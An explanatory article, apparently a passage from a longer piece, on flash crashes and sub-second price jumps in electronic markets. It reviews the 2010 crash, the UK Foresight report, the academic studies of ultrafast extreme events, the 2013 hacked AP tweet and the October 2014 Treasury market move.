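# Ultrafast Price Jumps and Later Flash Crashes as Evidence of Recurring Machine-Speed Failures

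## How computer-run markets work, and what a 2012 UK report warned of

A flash event is a large move in a market price that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. A flash crash is a downward flash event. The best-known one hit US shares and share futures on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Researchers and regulators have since studied many other flash events, from jumps in single shares lasting less than a second to market-wide disturbances in 2013, 2014, 2015 and 2016. Computer programs do much of the trading in these markets, and people often cite the episodes as evidence that interacting programs fail repeatedly and too fast for anyone to step in. Judging that claim requires some understanding of how prices form on an exchange.

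### The order book

Most large exchanges keep an electronic list of waiting offers to buy and sell, called the order book. Each entry is a limit order, an instruction to trade a set number of shares at a stated price or better. The table shows the waiting buyers for an invented share whose lowest asking price is $10.02, and how many shares each buys when someone sells 800.

| Price offered | Shares wanted | Shares bought |
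|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 100 | 100 |
| $9.98 | 200 | 200 |
| $9.90 | 300 | 300 |
| $9.50 | 400 | 200 |
| $9.00 | 500 | 0 |

The seller has used a market order, which trades at once at whatever prices are in the order book. The exchange matches it with the highest bid first and then works downward. The seller gets about $9.83 a share on average, but the last trade takes place at $9.50. Everyone else now sees a share price that has fallen 5%, although nothing has happened to the company.

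A sale of 100 shares would have left the price at $10.00. A market's liquidity is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much. It depends on the gap between the best bid and the best offer (two cents here), on the number of shares waiting near those prices, and on how soon new orders refill the book after a large trade. Millions of shares can change hands in a day even when few are waiting at any given second.

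Traders can also cancel their waiting orders at any moment, so a price can fall with no news and hardly any selling. Suppose the buyers at $9.98 and $9.90 cancel before the seller arrives with only 150 shares to sell. The first 100 sell at $10.00, but the next buyer is offering $9.50. With the full book, the other 50 would have sold at $9.98.

Stop-loss orders can deepen a fall. Investors use them to limit their losses by selling automatically once the price drops to a set level. In the earlier example of the 800-share sale, another investor might have left a stop-loss order for 300 shares at $9.60. The trade at $9.50 would trigger it, selling 200 shares to the remaining buyers at $9.50 and then 100 at $9.00. The price would then be down 10%, which might trigger the next stop-loss order. There may be almost no bids below the last serious one. After the 2010 crash, CME Group (2010), which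 runs the Chicago futures exchange, called for an end to "stub quotes" in the stock market, placeholder offers through which valuable shares could change hands for a penny.

### Why traders compete on speed

Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and who earn the difference. In the example, a market maker buys at $10.00 and sells at $10.02, earning two cents a share. Market makers risk losing money to traders with newer information. If bad news cuts the share's value to $9.90 while the market maker still bids $10.00, a faster trader sells to the market maker, who loses ten cents a share, five times the usual profit. Market makers therefore race to cancel old orders before others can trade against them. Speed also matters because the earliest order at a given price usually trades first, and because when the same share trades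 on several exchanges, the first firm to spot a gap between their prices takes the profit from closing it.

High-frequency traders (HFTs) have gone furthest in this race. Their programs place and cancel orders within milliseconds or less, often from computers housed next to the exchange's own. The UK Government Office for Science's *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012) gives estimates of their involvement as high as 60% of US share trading and 30–50% in Europe, though the figures depend heavily on how HFTs are defined. By then HFTs did most of the market making. They typically work with little capital, hold shares briefly, and have no duty to keep quoting prices when a market turns against them. But past crashes give no evidence that the human market makers before them reliably stepped in.

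### The crash of 6 May 2010

US markets were already nervous that day about economic news from Europe, and buyers were growing scarce by mid-afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. one institutional investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth more than $4 billion. Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the US futures regulator, wrote in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit", but that the markets "went into shock" with that sale. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives the official account of what followed, which the staff of the two US market regulators released on 30 September 2010. HFTs bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them on. Between 2:41 and 2:45 the futures fell about 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to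 the stock market. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, buyers came back, and by about 3 p.m. most shares had returned to sensible prices. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. More than a trillion dollars of market value was lost and mostly recovered within half an hour, and exchanges afterwards cancelled over 20,000 trades.

### What the Foresight experts found

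Foresight, a UK government programme that looks at long-range questions, studied computer trading over the ten years to 2022. HM Treasury sponsored the work, and the report appeared on 23 October 2012, according to the project's page, Foresight's *Future of computer trading* (2012). Clara Furse, a director of the Nomura bank, chaired a lead group of seven, most of them professors of economics or computer science. Over 150 academics took part, and the group commissioned more than 50 papers. The report's conclusions did not bind the government. The project also had advisers from the industry, including the heads of the London Stock Exchange and of RGM Advisors, a high-frequency trading firm.

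The Government Office for Science found that computers had improved liquidity and made trading cheaper on ordinary days. The most convincing evidence comes from cases where the technology changed for some shares and not others. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to automate the publication of its quotes, a few shares at a time, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, most clearly for large companies. When a single HFT firm started trading Dutch shares in 2007 and 2008, the gap for those shares shrank by about 30% within a year relative to Belgian shares, which the firm did not trade. Small British companies saw little of this improvement. It is also unclear whether pension funds gained from HFT itself. HFT activity jumped around upgrades that made the London exchange faster, but the trading costs of large investors did not measurably change.

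The experts found no direct evidence that HFT had made prices more volatile. Oliver Linton, a Cambridge economist in the lead group, reasoned that if it had, price swings during the trading day should have grown relative to swings overnight, when the market is closed, but this had not happened. A study of 39 exchanges found volatility and computer trading rising together, but the effect looked small and either could have caused the other. The experts also pointed out that average volatility is a poor guide to safety, because programs that smooth out small price differences nearly every day but fail badly once a year could well lower the average.

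### How a loop can build

The experts worried that instability could arise where small changes have large effects, where traders cannot tell what others know, and where the response to a price fall causes a further fall. Firms with little capital make all of this worse because they must sell quickly when prices drop. Crowding also makes it worse, because many firms that run similar programs or follow the same risk limits act together without agreeing to.

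The Government Office for Science described ten self-reinforcing loops of this kind. One of them follows the official account of 6 May 2010. The contract numbers below are invented, but the 9% is the actual setting of the investor's program.

1. A program sells a quantity equal to 9% of the contracts that the market traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If the market traded 10,000, it sells 900.
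2. HFTs buy them. The price slips, the HFTs reach the limit of what they are willing to hold, and they sell again within seconds, largely to one another.
3. The same contracts go round and round, and every pass counts as trading volume. Say the volume doubles to 20,000.
4. The program now sells 1,800 contracts in a minute, although no additional investor wants to own any. The price falls further and the HFTs sell again.

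Something like the third step certainly occurred. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes official findings that high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of the total volume, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. It is less certain that the whole loop explains the crash. The UK experts offered it as a possible mechanism and did not vouch for the official account.

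If the account is right, every program in it did what its owner intended. The UK study's most important idea is probably that a market can be unstable even if each program in it is stable when tested alone. Testing programs one by one therefore gives little assurance about the whole market.

Such loops do not need great speed. In October 1987, before HFT existed in its current form, investors tried to protect themselves with programs that sold shares as the index fell. These sales pushed the index down further, which triggered more selling. Speed changes who can interrupt the loop. Slower investors normally buy when they think a share has become cheap, but they need time to notice, and Johnson and Zhao, in a paper for the project, had already reported frequent large price moves lasting less than half a second.

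### Growing used to small failures

The experts also described a social cause of instability called "normalisation of deviance", an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed while studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. When something engineers expected to end in disaster does not, they decide it was less dangerous than they had thought and carry on. After losing *Challenger*, NASA repaired the faulty seal and considered the shuttle safe, but later lost *Columbia* too.

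Dave Cliff, a computer scientist in the lead group, and his co-author Northrop applied this to markets. Traders had seen very fast price changes before May 2010 and knew that these could end in a crash, yet market participants resisted the kind of safeguards that several British exchanges already had. On 1 September 2010 the flow of quotes exceeded its 6 May peak, but prices held and nobody ordered an official inquiry. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because a crash can be taken as confirming it, and so can a quiet year if it is read as a sign of complacency. Some of the supporting evidence, such as reports that price swings were getting faster, was anecdotal.

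### What the experts backed and rejected

The Government Office for Science most clearly supported trading halts, preferably ones that trigger before waiting orders can trade at absurd prices. It wanted exchanges to coordinate halts in times of general stress, because on 6 May traders had moved to other venues when the New York exchange tried to slow trading. The case for halts is weaker than this support might suggest, because studies of them gave mixed results and most dealt with slower markets. The best example in their favour is the five-second pause in Chicago. CME Group credited the pause with the recovery, but it was judging its own safeguard, and no one can observe what would have happened without it.

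The experts also favoured a common approach to the minimum step between quoted prices. If the step is tiny, traders can jump the queue by offering slightly more, so they have less reason to leave large orders waiting. The experts also asked for synchronised clocks across exchanges so that investigators could establish the order of events.

They advised against several more intrusive ideas:

- **Describing every trading program to the regulator.** Careful reading of the descriptions could cost around €1 billion a year. Firms change their programs often, and much of the danger comes from combinations of them.
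- **Forcing market makers to keep quoting.** Having to buy in a collapse could bankrupt them, and many would leave the business or post token quotes far from the market price.
- **Making orders stay in the book for a minimum time.** Market makers could not withdraw out-of-date prices, and would protect themselves by offering worse ones.
- **Capping the number of orders per completed trade.** A cap would hinder manipulation, but useful strategies as well.

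John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, called the report's overall message "mixed". Its reassuring findings were that markets worked better on most days, that crashes were rare and older than HFT, and that there was too little evidence to say what role HFT had played even in 2010. It also warned that liquidity could disappear just when people needed it, and that an extreme event could now unfold much faster than people could cope with.

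Smaller disturbances followed the 2010 crash. In February 2011 a faulty program sent 2,000 to 3,000 orders into the oil futures market in one second and moved the price by a dollar. In March some new exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of securities that trade like a single share, fell by as much as 98% after an apparent typing error. In June natural gas futures dropped 8.1% and recovered seconds later. The experts grouped these episodes together as failures of liquidity, although the immediate causes differed. If that grouping is right, fixing one faulty program or guarding against one typing error will not prevent the next disturbance. The episodes may instead have been separate accidents, each needing its own fix.

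## Price jumps that last less than a second

The disturbances of 2011 were too few and too varied to show whether fast markets keep failing for the same reason. Individual shares provide far more cases. Their prices sometimes jump by several percent and settle again before a person could notice. After the crash of May 2010, the data company Nanex searched trading records for such jumps. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* traces the usual definition of these jumps to a 2010 Nanex blog post.

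An ultrafast extreme event (UEE), also called a mini flash crash, is a move in the price of one share that meets three conditions:

- The price changes at least ten times in one direction without once changing in the other.
- The total move exceeds 0.8%.
- All of it happens in under 1.5 seconds.

UEEs include upward spikes as well as crashes. The price does not have to return to where it started, and many UEEs never reverse.

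### What Johnson and his colleagues measured

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 and found 18,520 ultrafast extreme events (UEEs), about 14 per trading day across all the shares. Neil Johnson was then a physicist at the University of Miami, and his co-author Eric Hunsader founded Nanex. The journal *Scientific Reports* published a later version in September 2013. In one example, shares in the bond insurer Ambac fell 14% in 25 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) on 4 November 2009, through 20 consecutive drops. In another, shares in the computer maker Super Micro rose 26%, also in 25 milliseconds.

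The team then tested whether the fastest events differed from slower ones in more than duration. They took all the events that lasted at least a certain time and checked whether their sizes followed a power law, a pattern in which doubling the size always cuts the number of events by the same factor. Price moves over minutes or days usually fit this pattern, and events of a second or more fitted it very well. As the team lowered the minimum duration to include shorter events, the fit broke down near 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes.

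Those times resemble human reaction times. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need at least about a second to notice a signal and act on it. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the market passes from a mixed phase, in which people and machines both move prices, to an "all-machine phase". They suggested that the change comes at a shorter duration for crashes because most investors own shares and respond faster to a fall than to a rise.

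The researchers measured the change in the distribution but inferred its link to human reactions. The data did not identify the traders, and 650 milliseconds is the time a person takes to recognise danger, before any move to buy or sell. The change may also be partly due to sample size, because about ten times as many events lasted 100–200 milliseconds as 900–1,000, and a statistical test rejects an imperfect pattern more easily when it has more cases. However, the team reported that other statistical measures showed the same transition.

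They also saw a connection with the financial crisis. The ten shares with the most UEEs all belonged to financial institutions, and the team compared the jumps to the tiny cracks that can appear in an aircraft's fuselage before it breaks. But the crisis could easily have caused the jumps, because all price moves grow in a crisis and more of them pass the fixed threshold of 0.8%. Low share prices would also add to the count. US exchanges normally quote prices in whole cents, so ten drops in a row lower any share price below $12.50 by more than 0.8%, and several bank shares were that cheap by late 2008.

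### The crowding model

Johnson and colleagues used a simple model of crowding to explain why machines alone would produce more jumps. In the model, N agents, which may be people or programs, all watch the same record of the last m price moves, each marked only as up or down. Each agent holds a few strategies, which are rules for whether to buy or sell after each possible record, and uses whichever has worked best lately. An agent stays out if all its strategies have done badly. The price moves according to the difference between the numbers of buyers and sellers.

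The model has 2^(m+1) different strategies, so a longer memory allows more variety. Its behaviour depends on the number of strategies per agent, η = 2^(m+1)/N. When η is below 1, agents outnumber strategies and many of them must act alike. The standard deviation of the price changes, σ, measures the typical swing:

- **Crowded (η < 1), two strategies per agent:** σ lies between about N/√(3 × 2^(m+1)) and √2 times that amount.
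- **Uncrowded (η > 1):** σ is about √(N × (1 − N/2^(m+1))).

The table works this out for 1,001 agents with a short and a long memory.

| | m = 3 | m = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Different strategies | 16 | 8,192 |
| η | 0.016 | 8.2 |
| Agents per strategy | about 63 | about 0.12 |
| Typical swing σ | 144 to 204 | about 30 |

If all 1,001 agents tossed coins to decide whether to buy or sell, most of their trades would cancel out, and the typical swing would be √1,001, or about 32. The swing in the long-memory market is slightly smaller. In the short-memory market, agents move in blocks of about 63. Sixteen independent blocks would give a swing of 63 × √16, or about 250, but the model's swing is smaller because blocks with opposite strategies partly cancel out. Doubling the number of agents doubles the swing in this crowded market because every block doubles in size. In the uncrowded, long-memory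 market, it raises the swing by a factor of √2 at most.

The model can also produce a crash and a rebound without any news. Suppose that, with m = 3, the strategies that have recently performed best prescribe selling after three falls in a row. After three falls, agents sell and the price falls again. The last three moves are still falls, so agents keep selling until those strategies no longer perform best. If the best-performing strategies also prescribe buying after three rises, the price can recover in the same way. Johnson and colleagues proposed using this mechanism to predict the length of real crashes from earlier price moves, but left the test to future work. A successful prediction would have been much stronger evidence than a resemblance between the model's output and the data.

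The weakest step is inferring memory from clock time. The team argued that programs acting within milliseconds must be simple and use little past information, which makes m small, while people add variety. That is plausible, but nobody measured m, N or the number of strategies in the real market. The formulas also assume that nearly every agent trades at every step. The team acknowledged that other explanations might fit and that choosing between them might require data on who traded. Johnson was less guarded in the university's press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), where he attributed the extreme events to "cyber mobs" of programs that attack part of the market.

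Some newer evidence favours crowding, which occurs when traders cannot tell how many others are competing for the same opportunity. *Crowdedness, Mispricing, Crashes, and Spikes* (2025) uses trades in the 30 shares of the Dow Jones index to build a measure of crowding. This measure predicted flash crashes and spikes more reliably than price volatility did. Crowding is therefore a useful warning sign, but predicting jumps does not show that crowding causes them.

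### How one order can empty an exchange

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, offered a more mundane explanation based on US trading rules. The same share trades on many exchanges, each with its own order book. The order protection rule forbids a trade at a worse price while another exchange displays a better one, but it protects only the best quote on each exchange, so bids further down the book are unprotected.

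An intermarket sweep order lets a trader comply with the rule and still trade very fast. The trader sends orders at the same moment to every exchange that shows the best price, each large enough to take the shares displayed there. The exchange that receives the main order can then fill it from its own book at once, without checking for better prices elsewhere. Suppose a trader wants to sell 700 shares and two exchanges have these bids:

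| Price bid | Shares wanted on exchange A | Shares wanted on exchange B |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 100 | 100 |
| $9.99 | 0 | 600 |
| $9.95 | 200 | 0 |
| $9.90 | 300 | 0 |

The trader sends 100 shares to exchange B and 600 to exchange A. On each exchange, 100 shares sell at $10.00. On A, the next 200 sell at $9.95 and the last 300 at $9.90, a 1% drop from the first price. Throughout, buyers on B were bidding for 600 shares at $9.99. A real UEE has at least ten price steps instead of two, but it can arise in the same way.

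Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 ultrafast extreme events from September to November 2008 and May 2010, four of the most volatile months in the period that Johnson's team studied. Sweep orders started 67.9% of them, and another 4.6% came from ordinary orders that the exchange partly sent to rivals with better quotes and partly filled from its own book. (The paper's text gives the combined share as 71.49%, but the figures in its table add up to 72.49%.) When Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds on 7 October 2008, 57 of the 58 trades were labeled as sweep orders.

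These labels come from the trading record, so this account has more direct evidence than the crowding model. They show which instruction traders used, but not why the book was too thin to absorb the orders. Golub and colleagues did not measure how often sweep orders go through without causing a jump. They suspected HFTs because the moves were so fast and ordinary investors cannot send such orders, but they presented this as speculation.

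Their broader claim, that splitting trading among many exchanges causes UEEs, is disputed. *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* (Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019) cites research by Félez-Viñas on about 3,000 events in Spain and Italy, which found that such splitting made these events rarer and recovery faster.

Golub's team also found that the jumps did some harm to other traders. The gap between the best buying and selling prices across all exchanges averaged 0.24% in the minute before an event and 0.58% in the minute after. In 38% of the events, no trade took place at the last displayed quotes, apparently because traders had cancelled them before the public data feed could report the cancellations.

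### Large orders and thin order books

One large sale can produce a run of ten falling prices by working down the order book. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested how often this happens. They found 5,529 UEEs among companies in the S&P 500 index in 2007 and 2008, and looked for the biggest single jump in the best quote during each one. That jump was at least 0.5% in 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, and it was big enough to pass the 0.8% threshold by itself in 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes. They attributed these jumps to single large market orders, which a person could have sent as easily as a program, and concluded that their results did not support Johnson's account.

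The study's data had timestamps accurate only to a second, so the researchers spread the trades evenly within each second and allowed events to last two seconds. They also assumed that only a large order could make the best quote jump, although cancelled bids can have the same effect. The study therefore shows that many UEEs can occur without a chain of programs reacting to one another, but it cannot rule out such chains.

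Whether an order is large depends on the order book it trades against. In 2008 Goldman Sachs had 124 UEEs and Apple had nine, and Braun's team found many empty price levels in Goldman's book and few in Apple's. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) developed this into a general explanation. They used more precise data on 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years, and found 526 UEEs in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between the best bid and offer tended to widen before an event, and the largest price jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. Many events came just after the main session opened at 9:30 a.m. or closed at 4 p.m., when traders cancel many orders and the book is filling up or emptying.

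Henrichs and colleagues infer that cancellations open gaps in the order book and that a market order then moves the price across one. In their account, it does not matter whether the orders come from high-frequency traders, slower programs or people. The similar patterns in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021 support this, since the mix of traders changed between those periods. The team did not have the full order book, however, and could not see who cancelled orders. They have good evidence that order books were thin, but their conclusion that interactions between programs do not appear to be responsible goes beyond that evidence.

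### Recovery and news

Johnson and colleagues thought news was an unlikely cause because people have so little time to receive it and act. Later price movements provide a partial check on this explanation. Braun and colleagues followed the 100 trades after each event. About 25% of UEEs had almost fully recovered after one trade, but fewer than 40% recovered completely, and about 30% regained less than a fifth of the move. Henrichs and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in the later years.

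*Cross-Section of Mini Flash Crashes and Their Detection by a State-Space Approach* reports that mini flash crashes become more common around major news, and suggests that they happen because markets absorb information ever faster. Its detection method is broader, so not all of its events are UEEs. The two views may be right about different events. A jump may reflect news about the company if the price stays at its new level, but is very unlikely to if the price returns to its old level after one trade.

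### Whether high-frequency traders cause the jumps

NASDAQ data that mark which trades involve high-frequency traders (HFTs) allow a more direct test. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found little evidence that HFTs cause extreme moves. When the price of a single share moved sharply, HFTs on average traded against the move, supplying liquidity to others.

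Most of these moves were not UEEs, however. Brogaard and colleagues divided the day into ten-second intervals and took the most extreme 0.1% of price changes, which had a median size of only 0.44%. Desagre and colleagues pointed out in their 2019 draft that if a price crashes and begins to recover within the same ten seconds, this method understates the crash and counts traders who helped the recovery as if they had acted during the fall.

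Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, instead followed each run of price changes from its actual start to its end. They also found no evidence that HFTs trigger the shocks, but HFTs in their sample made the shocks worse by adding to the imbalance between buying and selling. They stressed that the result depends critically on the method. Their finding is probably the better guide to sub-second events, because their method separates the fall from the rebound.

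Studies of longer events do not agree on who is responsible. Researchers at the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, found that the firms driving sharp moves in British shares in 2014 and 2015 were mainly those that trade for clients, some with technology like that of high-frequency traders (HFTs). *High-frequency trading during flash crashes* reports that HFTs used up liquidity during crashes even when the exchange rewarded them for providing it, and that slower traders stepped in to buy.

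### Why the counts do not show a trend

The studies counted different things, so the fall from 18,520 events to 526 and the later rise to 1,461 do not show that the problem improved and then got worse.

| Study | Period | Shares covered | UEEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | January 2006 to February 2011 | US shares generally | 18,520 |
| Golub and colleagues | Four volatile months in 2008 and 2010 | US shares generally | 5,140 |
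| Braun and colleagues | 2007 and 2008 | 478 large companies | 5,529 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 2014 | 100 heavily traded companies | 526 |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 2021 | 100 heavily traded companies | 1,461 |

Johnson's figure covers five years and many small companies, whose thin order books make jumps more likely. Dividing the counts by companies and years makes them a little easier to compare. With a two-second limit, Braun's figures come to about 5.8 events per company per year, and Henrichs's come to 5.9 in 2014 and 15.6 in 2021. But the 100 companies were more heavily traded, which should lower the rate, and the later study included trading outside the main session, which should raise it.

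UEEs also cluster so strongly that averages are misleading. October 2008 had 2,919, or about 127 per trading day. In 2021, 444 of the 1,461 events occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day, 28 January. Henrichs and colleagues link that day to a short squeeze, in which investors who had bet on a falling price had to buy as it rose. Without those 444 events, the 2021 total is still about twice that of 2014. UEEs clearly continued after the post-2010 safeguards, but these figures cannot show whether they became more or less common.

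### What remains of the "all-machine phase"

Johnson's team was right that people cannot intervene in such moves. Only programs and automatic safeguards can act before a 25-millisecond fall ends, though a person can start one by sending an order too large for the order book. The stronger claim, that crowds of interacting programs produce most of these jumps, remains unproven, and single orders in thin books look like a better explanation for a large share of them.

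Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, still described sub-second trading as all-machine but pointed to a different mechanism. In half a second of trading in the energy company Suncor, several batches of delayed trade reports reached the market together, and sharp price changes followed within milliseconds. Johnson suggested that programs relying on the slower data had wrongly treated each batch as a burst of new activity. This single example shows only that the events coincided. Johnson called for researchers to have access to data accurate to a microsecond (a millionth of a second), which was too expensive for most of them.

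Thin order books do not rule out crowding either. If many market-making programs thin the book by cancelling their bids in response to the same signal, that is crowding as much as if they had all sold. Such crowding is most likely to appear when several shares jump at once. Braun and colleagues recorded eight crashes within one second on 10 December 2008, across six energy companies and several exchanges. One large order in one share cannot explain these crashes, although news about oil or a fund selling the whole sector might. In Brogaard's data, too, the reassuring result held only for shares that moved alone. When several moved sharply together, HFTs took more liquidity than they supplied.

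## Programs that react to the same signal or stop quoting: April 2013 and October 2014

Crowding should be easiest to see when a whole market moves. Two such events followed the crash of 2010. In April 2013 everyone trading US shares saw the same false news. In October 2014 the price of US government bonds rose sharply and then fell back, for no reason anyone has found, while banks and trading firms offered to trade smaller and smaller amounts with one another.

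### The false tweet of 23 April 2013

Hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, reported what followed:

- **1:07:50 p.m.:** The tweet appears.
- **About 1:08:05 p.m.:** The first HFTs react, according to Eric Hunsader of Nanex.
- **Within minutes:** US shares are down 140 points, or about 1%. AP says that hackers sent the tweet, and prices recover as fast as they fell.

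*Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, by Karppi and Crawford, puts the fall in the value of the S&P 500 companies at $136.5 billion. This was mostly a loss on paper, because the figure includes the fall in price of every share, but only people who sold in those few minutes lost money.

Programs that read the news were the obvious possible cause. Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters already sold news formatted for trading programs, with individual words tagged and scored as good or bad. A message about explosions, the White House and an injured president would have scored very badly. The software company Streambase had let its clients feed tweets into their trading programs since 2009. Less than a year before the hack, Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, a think tank, had predicted that hackers could crash the market by using automated Twitter accounts to spread a fake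 news story.

Hunsader nevertheless thought people had made the first trades. Most trading programs respond to data within milliseconds, so 15 seconds is a very long delay. Most programs that used news also watched only for particular events, such as the monthly jobs figures. In his account, programs had probably registered the bad news without acting on it, then sold faster than usual once prices began to fall. A fifth of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds, faster than in May 2010.

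The delay rules out the simplest explanation, that programs read the tweet and sold at once, but it does not prove that people acted first. A program that waited to see how widely a story spread, as Cascio's scenario would require, might also need several seconds. Karppi and Crawford concluded that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the programs make it difficult to say what caused what. They studied what commentators wrote about the crash and had no record of who traded. Hunsader's account was also an inference from the timing. His account remains the more plausible one, but it does not fit well with his own comment that the market had become "a bunch of machines that act like lemmings".

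### False good news in April 2025

In a similar event on 7 April 2025, a false report pushed prices up instead of down. US shares had been falling steeply because of new tariffs when accounts on X, formerly Twitter, reported that the president was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. They attributed this to a White House adviser who had not said it. The television channel CNBC broadcast the claim and Reuters repeated it. Shares went from a large loss to a gain within minutes, then fell back when the White House called the report fake.

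Journalists helped to spread this story, so the chain was at least partly human. Traders who believed it also had good reason to buy. Shares soared two days later when the president really did announce a 90-day pause. A sudden move and reversal can therefore mean that traders reacted sensibly to false information and then corrected themselves. The same may be true of the AP tweet, since a 1% fall would not have been an absurd response to a real attack on the White House. Blaming the programs for more than their speed would require evidence that they pushed prices further than the news would have justified if true, and nobody has shown that for 2013.

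### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

Nobody has found a report, even a false one, behind the events of 15 October 2014 in the market for Treasury securities, the bonds with which the US government borrows. *Just Released* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, put the market's size at $12.7 trillion. Traders usually follow this market through the yield, the annual return a buyer earns at the current price. The yield falls when the price rises. Prices suddenly jumped that day and yields fell, although many people call the event a flash crash.

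The best account is the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by staff of the department, the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed and the two US market regulators. Unlike those who studied the AP tweet, the staff could see which firm placed each order, with times accurate to at least a millisecond. They covered trading in Treasury futures and on the main electronic platforms for the bonds themselves, and compared the day with 16 others. They had no data on trades between banks and their customers.

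Investors were already uneasy that morning about weak growth in Europe and the spread of Ebola. Many funds had bet that US interest rates would rise. As rates fell, they were losing money and closing those bets, which pushed yields down further. At 8:30 a.m. the government reported slightly weak retail sales for September. Based on past reactions, a surprise of that size should have lowered the ten-year yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but the yield fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes. The much faster move began about an hour after the report, with no further news.

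| Time on 15 October | Ten-year yield |
|---|---|
| Previous day's close | 2.20% |
| 9:33:19 a.m. | 2.02% |
| 9:39:39 a.m. | 1.86% |
| 9:44:35 a.m. | 1.99% |
| Close | 2.14% |

The price of a ten-year bond changes by roughly nine times the change in its yield, so the fall of 0.16 points meant a price rise of about 1.4% in six minutes. That would be modest for a single share, but it is large for bonds that investors treat as the safest and most easily traded in the world. The yield moved within a range of 0.37 points that day. It had covered a wider range on only three days since 1998, each time after major policy news.

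### What the banks and the fast firms did

The order book had been thinning since the retail sales report. Between 9:30 and 9:45 a.m., the ten-year bond's book held about 20% of its average for that time of day. Most of the orders in it normally came from large banks that deal in Treasury securities and from what the agencies called principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and almost entirely by program. Most people would call the biggest of these firms HFTs, but the agencies avoided the term because they could not define it clearly, and many of the smaller firms did not trade quickly.

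The two groups protected themselves differently. The trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered to trade much smaller amounts. In the futures market, the gap between the best prices averaged 1.2 ticks, the units in which traders quote prices, compared with about 1.05 on calm days. The banks moved their quotes far from the current price, and for short periods as prices rose they offered few or no bonds for sale. The trading firms' share of the best-priced orders for the bonds themselves therefore rose to about 80%, although they had also cut back.

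Some of the trading firms' programs also kept selling as the price rose and buying as it fell, as market makers do, while others did the opposite. A market maker who has sold too much may also need to buy, so the agencies checked whether that explained the second kind of trading. They found that most of the buying during the rise increased the risk a firm was already carrying, so it was not a way for market makers to balance their books. The two kinds of trading nearly cancelled out, and the firms as a group held about as much at the end of the twelve minutes as at the start.

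### How trading stayed heavy in a thin market

Trading volume set a record that day and ran at 6 to 10 times its usual level during the twelve minutes. Volume can be this high even when the order book is nearly empty, as long as traders keep refilling it.

Suppose a book normally shows $100 million of bonds near the best price, and $10 million trade each minute. If the book now shows only $20 million but traders refill it after every trade, $80 million can still change hands in a minute. Someone buying $1 million at a time will hardly notice a difference, but someone who needs $50 million at once will use up all the nearby offers and push the price up. The real figures were similar. Volume was 6 to 10 times normal and the book was a fifth of its usual size, so waiting orders turned over roughly 30 to 50 times as fast as normal.

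Trading continued for several reasons. The market-making programs continuously replaced their small orders, and the programs that followed the price kept taking them. Traders in general also split their trades into smaller ones. BrokerTec, one of the main platforms for the bonds, lets traders add to a deal at the price just agreed without first waiting in the order book. These additions made up most of the platform's volume during the event.

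Some firms also traded with themselves, which can happen when one of a firm's programs posts an offer and another accepts it. Such trades add to volume without changing what the firm holds. While prices were rising, they made up 14.9% of volume in the ten-year bond and 11.5% in its futures, compared with 5.6% and 2.7% on the comparison days. They also accounted for nearly a fifth of the excess of buying over selling in the ten-year bond during the rise. Other programs could have treated them as real demand, although the agencies did not establish that any did. They also reached no conclusion on whether the trades had moved prices or broken the law.

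### The search for a cause

Many ultrafast jumps in single shares happen when a large order hits a thin order book, and the investigators could test whether that explained this move. Two large purchases of ten-year futures arrived as the move began, one of about $300 million at 9:33:45 and one of about $210 million 22 seconds later. But orders of that size were common on other days, and neither moved the price much by itself. The sellers who had left the market around these purchases were slow to return, so the orders probably helped to thin the book. Stop-loss orders played little part, and the exchanges did not have to cancel any trades.

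The investigators also found that a few firms, which hardly traded that day, cancelled a very large number of futures orders far from the current price. At about 9:34 the exchange was receiving around 40 messages per millisecond and took longer to process each one. Some trading programs watch for such delays and change their behaviour in response. The delays could therefore have contributed to the move, but the evidence shows only that the delays and the move happened together.

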